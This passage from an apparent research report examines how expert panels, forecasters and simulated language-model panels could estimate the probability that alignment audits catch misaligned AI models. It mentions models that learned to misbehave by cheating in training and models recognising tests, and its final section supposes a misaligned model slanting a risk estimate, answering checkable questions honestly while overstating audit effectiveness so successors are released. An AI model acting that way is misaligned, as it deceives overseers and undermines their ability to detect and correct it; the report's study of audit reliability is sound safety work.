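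Most of the evidence therefore comes from cross-validation on the calibration questions. Cooke reports that performance weighting beat equal weighting in 45 of the 62 studies that Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani analysed. Its combined score for accuracy and information was typically about two and a half times as high. When they used only a few questions to set the weights, scores on those questions did not predict scores on the larger set, but performance weighting still beat equal weighting. A short test may therefore improve the combined judgment even if it is too short to measure how good each expert is.

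The benefit of performance weighting varies from panel to panel. Cooke took four recent studies, set weights using one or two questions, and scored the result on all the questions. In a study of Asian carp in the Great Lakes, performance weighting won in 97% of 120 trials. (Cooke gives 92% of 126, but the trials he lists add up to 120.) In a study of obstetric fistula, a childbirth injury, it won in only 38% of 55. All eight experts in the fistula study scored poorly overall. Cooke suggests that one of them may have done well on a question or two, received most of the weight, and then done badly on the rest. An audit panel could easily resemble the fistula panel, since its members would also have little data to learn from.

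These tests also come from other fields. *SEJ applications* (2022), a list of publications on structured expert judgment, has 47 entries on ecosystems and public health but only one on information security. The tests hold back questions of the same kind as those that set the weights, so they give little evidence of how well the weights work on a target question that differs from all the calibration questions.

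These results don't single out detection rates either. Industrial inspection would be a good place to study them, because inspectors can search test pieces that contain known cracks. Experts could estimate the share of cracks that inspectors will find, and a trial would then measure it. Researchers could do this with both artificial cracks and cracks that had grown in service, then check whether the experts who estimated the first rate well also estimated the second well. That would be closer to the problem with audits than the existing tests are. The panel's reliability specialists might also know of trials with unpublished results that could supply a calibration question or two, but anyone who knew the results would have to skip those questions.

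### Planted faults and natural ones

The main objection to testing a panel on audits is that almost all audits with known answers involve faults that researchers planted. Adding more questions about planted faults would not help, because an expert could predict the results of those audits very well and still have no idea how often auditors would catch a model that became misaligned on its own.

Cooke expects skill to carry over because he finds it implausible that experts who are more accurate than average on one set of questions would be consistently less accurate than average on another. At worst, he argues, they should do no better than experts chosen at random. This is persuasive when both sets concern the same subject, but it might fail for audits. Builders of deliberately misaligned models know how well each training method hides a fault, so they would probably do well on the calibration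 questions. If they also think their own models are typical, they could be worse than average at judging natural misalignment, and performance weighting would give them the most influence.

The objection is much weaker when the test is used to find overconfident experts. If an expert's 90% ranges miss half of the answers about planted faults, on which experiments have been published, there is little reason to trust their ranges on natural faults, about which much less is known. A low score is therefore a good reason to exclude an expert, but differences in score among those who pass are only a weak reason to prefer one to another.

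Calibration questions about planted faults cannot reveal a mistake that the whole panel makes about natural ones. All ten experts might be well calibrated on the benchmark and still expect natural misalignment to be easier to find than it is. Their combined distribution for the detection rate would then be too high, however the organisers weighted the experts.

The organisers can partly test whether the experts' weights carry over from planted faults to natural ones by holding back whole groups of questions instead of random ones. They could set the weights using questions about models trained with documents, then test them on questions about models trained with conversations. A harder test would use models that learned to misbehave because their training let them cheat, as Claude did in the experiment that Amodei described. With about five questions in each group, these comparisons would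 be rough. But if performance weights did no better than equal weights on the harder group, the organisers would have little reason to use them for the target question.

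## Turning disagreement into a parameter

Organisers can use calibration scores to weight the experts, but they still need a rule for combining the answers. Suppose three equally weighted experts give detection probabilities of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.30 after both rounds of an IDEA panel. The table compares three common rules. The miss rate is one minus the detection probability, and the last column assumes, as before, a 0.10 chance that the model is misaligned.

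| Rule | Detection probability | Miss rate | Misaligned and missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.027 |
| Average of log-odds | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.012 |
| Median | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.010 |

The choice of rule changes the remaining risk by a factor of almost three. The median is the easiest rule to reject here, because it would stay at 0.90 whether the lowest answer was 0.30 or 0.89.

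### What the rules assume

Statisticians call the arithmetic mean of probabilities a linear pool. It suits cases where one expert is right but nobody knows which. If each has a one-third chance of being right, the chance of a miss is (0.01 + 0.10 + 0.70)/3 = 0.27. Most of that comes from the third expert, so changing the first expert's answer from 0.99 to 0.999 would hardly affect the result.

Logarithmic pooling instead averages the experts' log-odds. These are 4.60, 2.20 and −0.85, and their average of 1.98 converts back to a detection probability of 0.88. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) points out that this rule gives substantial weight to experts' low probabilities. The lowest here is the first expert's 0.01 chance of a miss. If that expert lowered it to 0.001, the pooled chance of a miss would halve, from 0.12 to 0.06. An expert who claimed that audits never miss would push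 the pooled detection probability to 1, whatever the other two thought.

*No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) interprets logarithmic pooling as averaging the experts' evidence. By Bayes' rule, each independent piece of evidence adds an amount to the log-odds. If all three experts had started at even odds, each expert's log-odds would measure how much evidence they think there is, and logarithmic pooling would average those amounts. Averaging is reasonable when the experts have seen the same evidence and read it with different errors. If each had seen separate evidence, the analyst should add the log-odds instead, which would give 0.997. Adding would be unreasonable for experts on audits, because they have mostly read the same papers.

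Both works report that logarithmic pooling has performed very well on real data. But the 2014 study by Satopää and colleagues that both cite tested forecasts of whether particular events would happen, while a detection probability is a long-run share. If an analyst thinks each of the three shares is equally likely to be true, the laws of probability require using their arithmetic mean to calculate the chance of a miss. Averaging log-odds makes more sense if the experts' answers are noisy readings of one value in the middle. When experts disagree because they hold different theories about whether results on planted faults carry over, the true value may well be near one end of their range.

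A standard objection to the linear pool is that its result depends on whether the analyst updates on new evidence before or after averaging. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) credits Albert Madansky with showing this in 1964. Suppose the three answers concern one particular misaligned model, and the panel then learns something four times as likely if the auditors will miss the model as if they will flag it. Updating each expert's probability and then averaging gives 0.58, while averaging first gives 0.40. Averaging log-odds instead gives 0.64 in either order.

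The objection is weaker than it looks because it assumes that the experts' weights stay fixed. The third expert was the least surprised by the bad news, so should get more weight afterwards. If the analyst updates the weights as well as the probabilities, the linear pool gives 0.40 in either order.

### Averaging ranges or averaging distributions

Experts also give ranges. The analyst can combine these by averaging the experts' quantiles, much as IDEA averages their limits, or by averaging their whole distributions, as Cooke's model does. The table compares the results, using invented ranges around the same three answers.

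| | 5% quantile | Median | 95% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.998 |
| Second expert | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Third expert | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Averaging quantiles | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Averaging distributions | 0.14 | 0.89 | 0.996 |

Averaging the experts' quantiles gives a 90% chance that the detection probability lies between 0.62 and 0.84. Averaging their probabilities leaves more uncertainty and gives that range about a 7% chance. Both methods give the same mean, about 0.72, so a calculation that involves a single audit has the same result with either one.

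*A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (Krüger, 2024) shows that the uncertainty in a linear pool is the sum of the experts' average uncertainty and their disagreement. If we measure uncertainty by variance and treat the three best guesses as exact, the pool's variance is 0.094, all of it from disagreement. About 99% of it comes from the gaps between the third expert and the other two. Averaging quantiles discards most of this disagreement.

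For audits, the analyst should average the experts' distributions (a linear pool) rather than their quantiles, to preserve their disagreement. Most experts on Cooke's past panels were poorly calibrated, so overconfidence is the safer assumption. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, cites work by Stephen Hora, who found that a linear pool may be better calibrated than its members when they are overconfident. However, Krüger proves that a linear pool of perfectly calibrated experts is underconfident, and increasingly so as they disagree more. Averaging quantiles can give better calibration, and the review also cites a 2013 paper that recommends it on theoretical and empirical grounds.

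### Missing two misaligned models in a row

Disagreement matters most when a risk model covers more than one audit. Suppose a developer trains two misaligned models and audits both the same way. An analyst who has reduced the panel's answers to a single miss rate of 0.27 would put the chance of missing both at 0.27² ≈ 0.07.

That calculation treats the audits as independent, but the experts disagree about one unknown rate that applies to both. The chance of two misses is 0.01² = 0.0001 if the first expert is right, 0.10² = 0.01 if the second is, and 0.70² = 0.49 if the third is. The average is 0.17, more than twice the analyst's figure. For three misses in a row the gap is wider, with an average of 0.11 compared with 0.02 by the analyst's method.

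A miss on the first audit is evidence about which expert is right. Before any audit, each expert has a one-third chance of being right, but after a miss the third expert's chance rises to 86%. The probability that the next audit also misses is then 62% rather than 27%.

The expected number of misses is 0.54 whether or not the two audits share a miss rate. The chance that at least one of the two models goes undetected is 0.37 with a shared rate and 0.47 with independent audits. Assuming independence therefore overstates the risk if one undetected model is enough to cause the harm, and understates it if the harm requires several.

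Risk modellers often run thousands of simulated futures. They should draw the detection probability once for each future and use it for every audit in that future, because drawing a new value for each audit would give 0.07 again. Touzet and colleagues find that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such dependencies. Jackson and colleagues likewise say that most current AI risk models assume their parameters are independent, and that modellers can rarely justify this.

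The analyst also has to know what an expert's range means. Bojke and colleagues warn that experts drawing on their own experience may report how much cases vary instead of how unsure they are about the overall rate. An expert who answers "20 to 90" might be certain that audits catch 90% of easy faults and 20% of hard ones, with equal numbers of each. Audits would then miss 45% of faults overall, and the chance of missing the faults in two models picked at random would be 0.45² = 0.20. If the expert instead means that the overall rate is either 0.9 or 0.2, with equal probability, the chance is the average of 0.1² and 0.8², or about 0.33. The facilitator can tell which the expert means by asking how much their answer would change after seeing the results of a thousand audits.

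### The case against combining

According to a review by McAndrew and colleagues, researchers combine experts' answers to make forecasts more accurate, which they can check against outcomes, and to represent what the group collectively thinks. Nobody can yet check a detection probability for natural misalignment, so combining the panel's answers mainly serves the second purpose, and critics argue that it does this badly.

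Keith (1996) argues in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments* that the proportion of experts who hold a view is not the probability that the view is correct. If experts are weighted equally, the result depends on whom the organisers invite. Adding a fourth expert who agreed with the first would have made the mean miss rate 0.21, while adding one who agreed with the third would have made it 0.38.

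One remedy is to group experts by school of thought before combining their opinions. Ha-Duong (2008), in *Hierarchical Fusion of Expert Opinion in the TBM Application to Climate Sensitivity*, did this with 16 climate experts, using one rule to combine opinions within a school and a more permissive one across schools. An extra expert who repeats a colleague's view then adds little. But someone has to assign each expert to a school, and a researcher like Nanda, who works on interpretability and shares many of its critics' doubts, would be hard to place.

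Morgan goes further in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*. He thinks it is generally better to display the range of experts' judgments than to combine them, because if the experts are using very different models of the science, the combined distribution may not represent anyone's view. He and his colleagues asked ocean scientists how likely global warming was to shut down a major system of currents in the Atlantic. In *Insights from work on expert elicitation and projections*, he uses the results to show that individual answers can leave a very different impression from a consensus statement. He also suggests that the consensus judgments of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change may often be narrower than the ranges its scientists would give separately.

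Morgan is firmest about non-linear models, for which he says analysts should definitely not combine experts' distributions. The chance of two misses is a simple non-linear calculation. Running it separately for each expert and averaging the results gives 0.17. Averaging the experts' distributions first gives the same answer if the analyst draws from the full averaged distribution once per simulated future. For a single parameter, then, the error comes from replacing the distribution with its mean.

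His warning matters more when experts disagree about several parameters at once. Suppose one expert gives a 0.02 chance that a model is misaligned and a 0.10 chance that an audit would miss the misalignment, while another gives 0.30 and 0.70. Multiplying each expert's answers gives a 0.002 and a 0.21 chance that the model is misaligned and the audit misses it, and these average 0.106. An analyst who averaged each parameter first would get 0.16 × 0.40 = 0.064. This figure is lower because it ignores that the expert who thinks misalignment is more likely also expects audits to miss it more often. Organisers should therefore keep each expert's answers together until the end of the calculation.

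### Why a decision still needs weights

Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe, two critics of performance weighting, argue that policy-making often needs "a single representation of the uncertain quantity". In *Our Knowledge of the World is Often Not Simple*, Morgan (2015) replies that decision-makers want one because it makes their lives easier, and that they should not hide behind a procedure that masks important disagreements.

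Morgan is right about what to publish, but a developer still has to decide whether to release the model. Suppose it would do so only if the miss rate were below 0.20. The first two experts' answers support release and the third's does not, so the developer must decide, at least implicitly, how much weight to give the third.

The organisers can help without choosing the weights, by calculating how much weight on the sceptical third expert would change the decision. If the first two experts share the remaining weight equally, the pooled miss rate reaches 0.20 when the third expert's weight is about 22%. The developer then only has to decide, and defend, whether the third expert has more than a 22% chance of being right. Equal weights, which most panels use, would give the third expert 33%, enough to withhold the model.

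Sometimes no weights are necessary. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold*, a study of river rehabilitation, recommends that analysts consider analyzing divergent judgments separately to see how they affect the result. For example, all three experts might agree that letting auditors retrain the model helps more than doubling their hours. Jackson and colleagues make a similar point about risk models that disagree about the size of a risk but rank the interventions in the same order.

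### How seismologists represent a divided field

Engineers who design nuclear plants need to know how often an earthquake will shake a site beyond a given strength. *Use of Technical Expert Panels* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1998) explains that the data often support several models, and that the resulting disputes have led to disagreement over how strong an earthquake a plant should withstand. According to the NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies*, two major studies had reached very different results, both for individual experts and for the averages. The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which included Budnitz and his co-authors, developed a procedure to deal with these disagreements.

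A SSHAC study is meant to represent the centre, body and range of the technically defensible interpretations. The centre is the best-supported value, the body is how probability spreads around it, and the range includes minority views that the evidence doesn't rule out. Some experts act as proponents and argue for their own models, while others act as evaluators, who must set aside their favourite model and judge how well supported each one is. The evaluators build a logic tree, in which each branch is a model with a weight, and record their reasons for the weights.

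An audit panel could borrow this division of roles. Someone who believes that interpretability catches nearly everything could argue for 0.99 as a proponent, then, as an evaluator, give the sceptics' model a fair weight. This answers Keith's objection, because the weights no longer depend on how many people hold each view. The evaluators would still rely on subjective judgment, and a small team that mostly worked for AI companies might decide too quickly that a sceptical view was indefensible.

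Seismologists also have more evidence to use when they set the weights. When they updated their ground-motion models for central and eastern North America in 2013, they weighted the alternatives partly by how well each matched recorded earthquakes. There is no comparable record of naturally misaligned models.

### Making the disputed premise explicit

When experts disagree about a premise, organisers can make the premise part of the calculation instead of averaging the experts' estimates. Morgan describes a precedent from the 1990s, when John Evans and colleagues studied the cancer risk from low doses of formaldehyde. Health experts used probability trees to judge how likely each of several biological models was to be correct, and the risk estimate followed from those judgments.

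For audits, the premise might be that auditors catch naturally misaligned models about as often as comparable models with planted faults. Suppose an expert gives this premise a probability of 0.4, and estimates the probability of detection at 0.8 if the premise is true and 0.2 if it is false. The expert's overall detection probability is then 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44.

An expert who answered only 0.44 would look moderately pessimistic about audits. The breakdown shows that this expert thinks audits work either well or badly, and probably badly. It also gives the right answer for repeated audits, because the premise is either true for all of them or false for all of them. The chance of two misses in a row is 0.4 × 0.2² + 0.6 × 0.8² = 0.40, whereas squaring the overall miss rate of 0.56 would give 0.31.

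The same breakdown can show where experts disagree. Two colleagues might both accept 0.8 and 0.2 but give the premise probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Their overall estimates would then be 0.74 and 0.26, and the whole difference would come from the premise. If their estimates still differed widely when the facilitator told them to assume that results transfer, they would also disagree about something else, and the organisers should look for another premise.

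The breakdown also makes new evidence easier to use, because the expert doesn't have to guess how far to move the overall estimate. Suppose an auditing game uses models that became misaligned by accident, and its outcome is three times as likely if audit results transfer as it is if they don't. The expert's probability for the premise would rise from 0.4 to 0.67, and the overall detection probability would rise from 0.44 to 0.60.

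The premise needs to be defined as precisely as the target question. "About as often" could be defined as within ten percentage points, so that a clairvoyant could say whether the premise was true. Two branches are a simplification because the real gap could be any size, but an expert who finds them too crude can add a third, intermediate branch.

Organisers can't treat every dispute this way, because four true-or-false premises give 16 combinations and an expert would have to supply a detection probability for each one. The premises may also be related. Jackson and colleagues point out that the number of possible correlations grows quickly, from 10 pairs among five parameters to 45 among ten.

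The organisers could use Morgan's card-sorting exercise to find the one or two premises that matter most. Each card names a factor that might affect the quantity being estimated. Experts sort the cards by how strongly each factor influences that quantity, then again by how much it contributes to their uncertainty. The auditors' budget might rank high on the first list and low on the second, because everyone knows what it is. Whether results transfer would probably rank high on both.

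### Adding new results to the experts' estimate

A panel's estimate can serve as a prior, a starting distribution that the analyst updates as results come in. The beta distribution makes the arithmetic easy. A Beta(3, 2) prior has a mean of 3/5 = 0.60 and carries about as much information as five audits, three of which detected the fault. If auditors then catch 12 of 16 misaligned models, the analyst adds 12 to the first number and 4 to the second, which gives Beta(15, 6), with a mean of 0.71.

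That treats each result as fully relevant to the target question. If the faults in the 16 models were planted, the analyst might count each model as a quarter of a result, which statisticians call a power prior. The analyst then adds 3 and 1, which gives Beta(6, 3) and a mean of 0.67.

| | Distribution | Mean | 90% interval | Two misses in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | Beta(3, 2) | 0.60 | 0.25 to 0.90 | 0.20 |
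| Quarter weight | Beta(6, 3) | 0.67 | 0.40 to 0.89 | 0.13 |
| Full weight | Beta(15, 6) | 0.71 | 0.54 to 0.86 | 0.09 |

The discount barely affects the mean, because the results are fairly close to what the prior predicted. It has more effect on the lower end of the interval, which falls from 0.54 to 0.40, and on the chance of two misses.

A single beta curve is a poor fit for a panel as divided as the one that answered 0.99, 0.90 and 0.30. The beta distribution with the same mean and variance as those answers puts most of its probability near 0 and 1, which matches none of the three experts' views. The analyst should fit a curve to each expert's range and update the experts' weights along with their curves. If the analyst ignored the ranges and treated the three answers as exact, the 16 results at full weight would give the second expert more than 99% of the weight and raise the pooled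 estimate to 0.90, although the auditors caught only 75% of the models.

A discount does not correct for bias. With quarter weight, the estimate moves towards 0.75 more slowly, but it will still get there with enough data. With 1,200 detections in 1,600 trials, the mean would be 0.75 and the 90% interval 0.71 to 0.78, even if every fault was planted and natural faults were much harder to find.

Experts can assign a probability to the disputed premise that results on planted faults transfer to natural ones. Data on planted faults then change the estimated detection probability only for the case where the premise is true. If an expert gives the premise a probability of 0.4 and expects audits to catch 20% of misaligned models if it is false, the expert's overall estimate cannot exceed 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52. This limit holds even if auditors catch every planted fault in thousands of trials.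 Raising the estimate further would require evidence about natural faults.

### Who sets the discount

A developer who could choose the discount after seeing the results could improve its own score. If the auditors caught 12 of 16, it could count the trials at full weight and report 0.71. If they caught only 4 of 16, it could argue that the trials had limited relevance and count them at quarter weight, which would raise its score from 0.33 to 0.44. Whoever sets the discount should therefore commit to it before the trials begin.

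The discount depends on how closely planted faults resemble natural ones, so the panel is better placed to set it than the developer or the analyst. Experts may find it hard to say what fraction of a natural case a planted one should count as, so the facilitator can ask an easier question: "If auditors caught 12 of 16 models with planted faults, what would your new estimate be?" For an expert with a Beta(3, 2) prior, an answer of 0.67 implies that a planted case counts as about a quarter of a natural one, and 0.65 implies about a sixth.

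Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe wanted a similar separation of roles. Some argued that developers should have to produce at least the baseline risk models, which outside evaluators could then challenge or extend with independent information. Participants also warned against letting the same organisation provide services to a developer and later audit it. For the discount, an outside evaluator could recalculate the detection probability at zero, quarter and full weight to show whether the choice affects the decision.

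### Auditing old models again

EleutherAI's proposal to audit old models again with newer tools is one of the few ways to get data on natural faults.

Suppose a developer's audits flagged six models that later investigation confirmed were misaligned. Years later, better tools reveal three more misaligned models among those that had passed. The old audits then caught at most 6 of 9 misaligned models, or 67%, because the new tools may also miss some. If the new tools find only half of the models that the old audits missed, there were six such models and the old detection probability was 50%.

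The new tools' success rate on models that escaped the old audit is hard to establish. Those models are probably harder to catch than typical ones, so a rate measured on typical models would be too high and would make the old audit look better than it was. These results also need to be discounted because old models are less capable than current ones. Results from auditing games need a discount for a different reason, which is that the faults are artificial, so the two kinds of evidence complement each other.

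Before using any of these results to update the prior, the organisers should compare them with what the panel expected. Jackson and colleagues recommend this kind of partial validation, in which researchers test one component of a risk model when they can't test the whole. They have in mind trials of how much an AI model helps novice attackers, but a second audit of old models could serve the same purpose. If the panel had predicted two or three newly discovered faults and the auditors found fifteen, it would make more sense to ask the experts what they had misunderstood than to update the old estimate.

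### When to ask the panel again

Updating an estimate works only when the new results bear on the same question. If, for instance, the next generation of models recognises nearly every test, or auditors have a tool that did not exist when the panel met, the old estimate concerns a different audit from the one now performed.

The workshop participants did not agree on how often to update a risk model, but they generally thought that substantial changes in the evidence should trigger updates, in addition to any fixed schedule. Their examples included the release of a significantly more capable model, the results of a new evaluation and the failure of a core assumption. Jackson and colleagues also suggest listing the assumptions behind each parameter, with the evidence for each assumption and the confidence in it. For a detection probability, the list would include the models' benchmark scores,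 how often they recognise that they are being tested, whether their written reasoning is still readable, and what tools the auditors have.

Some triggers for a new elicitation can be numerical. Under the Beta(3, 2) prior, the chance of two or fewer detections in 16 fully relevant trials is about 3%. A result that poor should prompt a new elicitation, because the experts have probably misjudged something that updating the prior won't correct. So should a serious incident involving a model that passed its audit, even though a single miss would barely change the mean.

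"A more capable model" is too loose a trigger for reconvening a panel that may need five months to prepare and answer, because developers could release several such models in that time. The organisers could instead specify how far a benchmark score must rise above those in the original question. Until the panel meets again, they can widen the old distribution by scaling down both of its parameters. For example, halving Beta(6, 3) to Beta(3, 1.5) keeps the mean at 0.67 but raises the chance of two misses in a row from 0.13 to 0.15.

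## Forecasters and language models in place of specialists

Few people understand both alignment audits and probability. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe had found the same shortage in other areas of AI risk, where useful estimates require deep knowledge of both the subject and AI development. Expert panels are also slow, with a three-round Delphi study typically taking three to four months. The participants considered using good general forecasters, or language models that play the part of experts, in place of specialists.

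### Generalist forecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament for 169 superforecasters and domain experts. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions that now have answers. Overall, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields, but they did worse on AI. They had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI systems achieved on four benchmarks, while experts had assigned 24.6%. Both probabilities were low, and across all subjects, individuals in both groups were no more accurate than a rule that simply extended the current trend.

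An earlier experiment by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt had a similar result. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), machine-learning researchers and superforecasters both underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, but superforecasters did so by more. By the second year, the researchers were better calibrated, while the superforecasters' estimates were still too low.

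More recent surveys show a smaller gap between experts and superforecasters, but both groups still underestimate AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on a hard programming benchmark to reach 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, though a commenter pointed out that this was on only 15 problems. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a spring 2026 survey in which both groups predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Their medians were about three and a half hours, and METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model before the survey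 closed.

None of these questions concerned interpretability or audits. Forecasters who tend to underestimate AI progress could err in either direction about audits, because they will underrate both the agents that run audits and the models that evade them. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an AI forecasting system, warns that superforecasting skill in one domain does not necessarily transfer to another. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-run questions was also almost uncorrelated with beliefs about long-term risks. Accuracy in predicting next month's benchmark results may therefore be a poor guide to whose judgments about naturally misaligned models to trust.

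Generalists could still join a panel alongside specialists. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey in which eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters predicted how AI progress would accelerate, given various hypothetical evaluation results. Organisers of an audit panel could similarly ask panellists how their estimates would change if auditors caught 4, 8 or 12 of 16 planted faults. Comparing the two groups' answers would show whether specialists react to new results more or less strongly than people with no stake in the field.

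### Language models as predictors of AI research

Some calibration questions for an audit panel are about how well a new tool will work, and language models have shown some ability to predict such results. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could predict which of two research ideas would do better on a set of benchmarks. Their system, a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 that could look up papers, was right 64.4% of the time on language-processing research, much more often than 25 human experts. It was right 63.6% of the time on unpublished ideas, so it wasn't just recalling results.

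Models do worse when the question is whether an advance will happen at all. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), accuracy on that question ranged from 46.4% to 51.6% across scientific fields, about the same as guessing. Estimating a detection probability is a different task again, because an expert can know which of two auditing tools is better without knowing how often either one works.

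### A simulated Delphi panel

In *Scalable Delphi*, Tobias Lorenz and Mario Fritz ran the whole elicitation with language models. They gave five copies of a model different personas, including a malware analyst, a former intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. Each persona read the same evidence and gave an estimate with written reasons. A mediator model then summarised the estimates and the main arguments for higher and lower values, without saying who gave them, and the personas revised their answers. Running SaferAI's ransomware questions this way took about 11 minutes and cost $11 with GPT-5.1 or $76 with Claude Opus 4.1.

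Nobody can directly check estimates of an unobservable quantity, so Lorenz and Fritz required that any reliable estimator estimate similar, observable quantities accurately and improve when it has more relevant evidence. They treated sensible written reasons and agreement with human experts only as supporting evidence.

To test accuracy, they used three cybersecurity benchmarks with published success rates for 10 to 23 AI agents. They hid one result at a time, showed the panel the others and asked it to estimate the missing one. Estimates from GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true values, where 1 is perfect. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other agents. To test how the panel used evidence, they withheld the names of the agents and benchmarks. On two of the three benchmarks,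 the correlations then fell from above 0.9 to slightly below zero.

The correlations make the task look harder than it was. On one benchmark, agents repair software flaws far more often than they find them, so an estimate based only on the type of task already correlates at 0.79 with the true values. Within each type of task, the panel's correlation was 0.71. On another benchmark, the panel made its largest errors when the hidden agent was better than all the others, which forced it to extrapolate. Estimating how often auditors catch natural misalignment is entirely extrapolation, because there is no table of similar audits with only one result missing.

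The accuracy test also used a single round, so it isn't evidence that the mediator's feedback helps. The personas' ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark, and Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating those ranges as calibrated.

### Human and simulated experts on ransomware

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, SaferAI had already compared human and simulated experts on its ransomware model. It gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five personas and asked it the questions that nine human experts had answered. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and always within 15%. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences accumulated, and the human experts' answers implied a much larger increase in total risk than the simulated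 experts' answers did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

The simulated experts also disagreed less with each other than the human experts did, and their estimates were less consistent. They sometimes estimated that a more capable AI system would help attackers less, although according to the prompt it could do everything the weaker one could. The human experts became more uncertain as they considered more capable AI, but the simulated experts' uncertainty showed no clear pattern. In two of SaferAI's other scenarios, current AI appeared to reduce the risk from attackers, partly because the simulated experts had replaced wide, lopsided baseline ranges with narrow, symmetrical ones.

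Lorenz and Fritz repeated the ransomware study with two other models. Fritz also co-wrote SaferAI's study, so this was not a fully independent check. Both simulated panels again gave probabilities close to those of the human experts. The table shows median estimates of two quantities for the most capable AI in the study.

| | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
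| Number of attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker each year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly gave lower estimates than the human experts, while Claude Opus 4.1 gave much higher ones. An analyst therefore can't correct simulated estimates with one fixed adjustment, even across models from the same developer.

The human and simulated experts agreed closely on probabilities, but a small difference in detection probability can imply a large difference in how many misaligned models audits miss. An estimate of 0.99 is within 6% of an estimate of 0.94, yet it implies that audits miss only a sixth as many. The human and simulated experts had also started from the same baseline figures, which would tend to keep their answers close together. Lorenz and Fritz found that simulated panels generally matched human ones near known baselines and diverged further away,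 and audits of naturally misaligned models have no such baseline.

### Why agreement is weak evidence

Simulated experts could agree perfectly with human experts and still be inaccurate. The superforecasters and experts in the recent surveys agreed with each other about AI progress, but both groups underestimated it, so a language model that matched their forecasts exactly would have underestimated it too.

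Human experts also disagree, so it matters which of them the model matches. In an earlier study led by SaferAI's Malcolm Murray, two human panels estimated how likely an attacker with AI help was to develop malware successfully. Their answers differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points. When Lorenz and Fritz put the same questions to GPT-5.1, its answers were on average within 5.0 points of one panel's and therefore at least 11.6 points from the other's. Murray and colleagues also report that their simulated experts agreed closely with one of two human groups, but nobody knows which group was right.

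Adding personas does little to make a simulated panel more diverse. On the ransomware questions, different personas on the same model initially differed by 2.4 percentage points per task, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the mediator's feedback, the difference between personas fell to 0.5 points, but the difference between models was still 4.4. If the errors of five personas had a correlation of 0.9, the panel would provide about as much information as 1.1 independent experts. An analyst who pooled the personas' distributions would get a narrow result even if informed people disagreed widely. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by first-round differences and differences between models instead.

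Language models may also have seen the answers to calibration questions during training. Lorenz and Fritz checked for this by asking models to state one benchmark's results from memory. The average errors were 18.9 points for GPT-5.1 and 13.4 for Claude Opus 4.1, compared with 4.5 and 4.9 when the models were given evidence, so memory alone doesn't explain their accuracy. Anyone testing simulated experts on audits would have to repeat this check with each new model, because later training data are more likely to include *AuditBench* and the published auditing games. Basing the questions on unpublished results avoids this problem, as it does with human experts. Fatigue doesn't limit how many questions a model can answer, so organisers could ask hundreds of these instead of 15, if they could find that many.

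### Estimators built like the models under audit

Jackson and colleagues raise a more basic objection, which they call epistemic circularity. The systems that produce the estimates are built on the same architectures as the systems they assess. As models become more capable and more aware of being evaluated, their estimates may become more biased or may serve aims other than assessing risk objectively.

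This is a moderate worry for ransomware. A language model has no obvious stake in how many criminals attack small businesses, and analysts can compare some of its answers with crime records. The objection is much stronger for audits, even if the estimating model is honest. The *AuditBench* agent is itself a Claude model. If it overlooked a clue because the clue seemed innocent, another Claude model estimating the agent's success rate might make the same mistake, and so overestimate that rate.

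A dishonest estimator would be worse. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a developer's training has produced misaligned models, and the developer asks one of them to estimate the detection probability. The detection probability only matters if the audited model is misaligned, and in that case an estimator from the same training would probably be misaligned too. The risk of a dishonest answer is therefore highest when the estimate matters, and could exceed 10%. A model that wanted its successors released would have a reason to overstate how well audits work.

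Calibration questions might not expose this, because a capable model could tell that a question about a benchmark run has a checkable answer and one about a hypothetical population of models does not, and answer only the first honestly. Human panellists with shares in an AI company could do the same, but organisers can ask them to declare their interests. Using another developer's model as the estimator would help, though it may have learned from much of the same text and could have similar faults. Jackson and colleagues do not cite a case of a model slanting a risk estimate in this way.

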